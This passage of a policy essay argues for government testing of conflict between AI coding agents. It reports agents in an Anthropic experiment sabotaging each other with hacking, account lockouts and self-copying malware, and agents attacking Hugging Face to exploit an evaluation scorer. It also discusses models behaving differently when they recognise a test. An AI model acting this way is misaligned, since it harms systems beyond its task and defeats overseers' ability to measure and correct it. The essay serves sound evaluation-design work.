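An official could reasonably object that the companies involved should handle a conflict between two coding agents. CAISI's mandate centres on national security, and The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* describes the latest American tests as voluntary checks of models' hacking abilities.

The best reply is that the agents in Anthropic's experiment fought by hacking, locking accounts and writing malware that copied itself. A standard cyber evaluation measures whether a model can do this when told to, while a conflict evaluation would show whether it does so without being told, because another agent is in its way. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says interactions between agents could make it harder to predict how cyber incidents escalate. CAISI could therefore test for conflict without a new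 mandate, and AISI's criteria for choosing risks are already broad enough to include it.

A harder objection to answer is that nobody has established how conflict between agents would lead to severe harm. In a research agenda, the non-profit EA Foundation says that destructive conflict and coercion could be catastrophic if the actors involved use transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the course of civilisation. But the agenda is about future systems, and the harm done when three agents wreck a test server is far from catastrophic.

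For conflict between agents to cause severe harm, the agents would need to control something important, such as a power grid or a hospital's supplies, and do damage faster than people could stop them. An institute can test parts of that path by measuring how quickly agents escalate, whether they stop when a person tells them to, and whether the damage reaches anyone outside the dispute. If agents reliably stop on command, there is much less reason to worry about severe harm. The lack of an agreed path is therefore a better reason to design tests around these steps than to avoid testing altogether.

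### Whether the tests predict anything

The most detailed criticism of conflict tests comes from a group that wants more research on conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, a post from November 2025 with a subtitle that begins *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*, makes four main points:

- Simple games are too unlike real situations, while in complex ones it is hard to separate willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability.
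- Small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour, and models have probably seen the classic games in training.
- An agent that is bad at pursuing goals may appear cooperative because it can't work out how to gain by defecting.
- Models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

The foundation suggests measuring properties of individual agents instead, such as whether an agent keeps promises when it would gain by breaking them, uses threats or is easy to exploit. Researchers would also have to establish how each property affects outcomes when agents interact. One study of agents sharing a resource did this and found that they used it more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The foundation would still use simulations to check predictions based on these properties.

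This is a good research plan, but it doesn't remove the need to test agents together. A later version of the argument, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, says researchers should also study properties that appear only when agents interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives high priority to evaluating tendencies that lead to conflict.

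Anthropic's experiment also addresses some of the criticism. Its agents had ordinary programming tools and a realistic job, and the researchers based the scenario on behaviour they had seen in real use. They haven't published how often that behaviour occurs, so the experiment shows that such conflicts can happen but not how common they are. The agents could also pursue a goal against opposition, which the foundation doubted that the models available in 2025 could do.

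An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it thinks evaluators are watching, or worse because it thinks nobody real will suffer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in an evaluation, and they attacked because of what they believed about its scorer. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, a Mythos Preview agent worried that locking the others out might harm "real colleagues". An institute could make the tasks realistic, search the transcripts for signs that agents recognised the test, and compare conflict rates between transcripts with and without those signs. The search would miss a model that recognised the test but never mentioned it.

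### Staff time and the cost of a test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has had little staff time to spare. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the July incident and assigned several teams to security work. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most of its testing. A conflict evaluation would need the same staff and, because agents in conflict may write malware, the same secure environment. AISI could save time by paying outside researchers to build the scenarios, which its own staff would then run with unreleased models.

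The number of episodes depends on how small a change the institute wants to detect. Suppose it wants to know whether a deadline makes sabotage more common, and would be concerned by a rise from 2% of episodes to 6%. It runs one set of episodes with a deadline and another without. At the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting that rise requires about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.06 − 0.02)² ≈ 370

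episodes in each set. The first bracket holds the standard values for that significance level and chance of detection. The second measures how much the results vary by luck.

Seven models make 7 × 8 / 2 = 28 pairings, counting each model with itself. Running one set for every pairing takes about 10,400 episodes, while testing each model alone takes about 2,600. Both figures double when the institute adds the second set.

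If each episode lasted four hours and 100 ran at once, 10,400 episodes would take about 17 days. Reading the transcripts would be harder. METR used about $400,000 of free API credits in an investigation that covered around 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 per transcript. At that rate, analysing 10,400 transcripts would cost about $3 million, though the cost would probably be lower because METR's transcripts were extremely long. Even with that spending, METR found its AI analysts unreliable.

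An institute can reduce the number of episodes if it accepts a less detailed answer:

| Design | Episodes in each set | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measure all 28 pairings separately | 10,400 | Rises smaller than the target |
| Test each model against one fixed opponent | 2,600 | How it treats other opponents |
| Run all pairings and combine the results for each model | 1,500 | A problem confined to one pairing |
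| Run all pairings in a scenario where sabotage is common, looking for a rise from 20% to 60% | 560 | How often sabotage occurs in calmer conditions |
| Run all pairings and combine all the results | 370 | Differences between models |

The third design needs fewer episodes than testing each model alone, because an episode between two different models provides evidence about both. Each model appears in seven pairings, so running 53 episodes per pairing gives about 370 episodes for each model.

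The institute could sensibly start by testing models from different companies together in a scenario like Anthropic's, where sabotage is common. It could then run more episodes with the worst pairings and with those that companies are most likely to use together. It would need to judge these pairings on the new episodes alone, because among 28 comparisons at the 5% level, one or two would be expected to seem significant by chance.

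Institutes would save more time by replaying episodes from the moment a dispute begins, as AISI and Anthropic did with the attack on the open-source project, provided all the agents keep acting from that point.

### What a government could do with the result

AISI cannot block a release, but it can show a developer the transcripts while there is still time to change the model. The Vending-Bench Arena example suggests that a developer can sometimes fix such behaviour by changing the model's training. When two companies' agents clash, AISI could also show both companies the same evidence, if its agreements with them allowed it.

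In many of the episodes that ended well, Anthropic's agents removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions clashed and asked for a person to decide. CAISI could write a voluntary standard that requires an agent to do this as soon as it finds another agent changing the same files. It could then run the scenario with and without the rule to see whether the rule reduces sabotage.

If tests found a high rate of sabotage, the EU's AI Office could question a company's decision not to treat conflict between agents as a systemic risk. Any government could also use the results when it buys AI systems. A health ministry that saw two suppliers' agents sabotage each other in tests could refuse to let both change the same records, or require a person to settle disputes between them.

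Finding a low rate of conflict would also be useful. If agents from different companies usually stopped and asked for help, even in a scenario designed to provoke conflict, an institute could justify assigning staff to other risks. That conclusion might not hold for long, since the results in Anthropic's experiment changed greatly between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5. An institute would have to repeat the test as new models came out, so a small test it could run several times a year would be more useful than a single survey of all 28 pairings.
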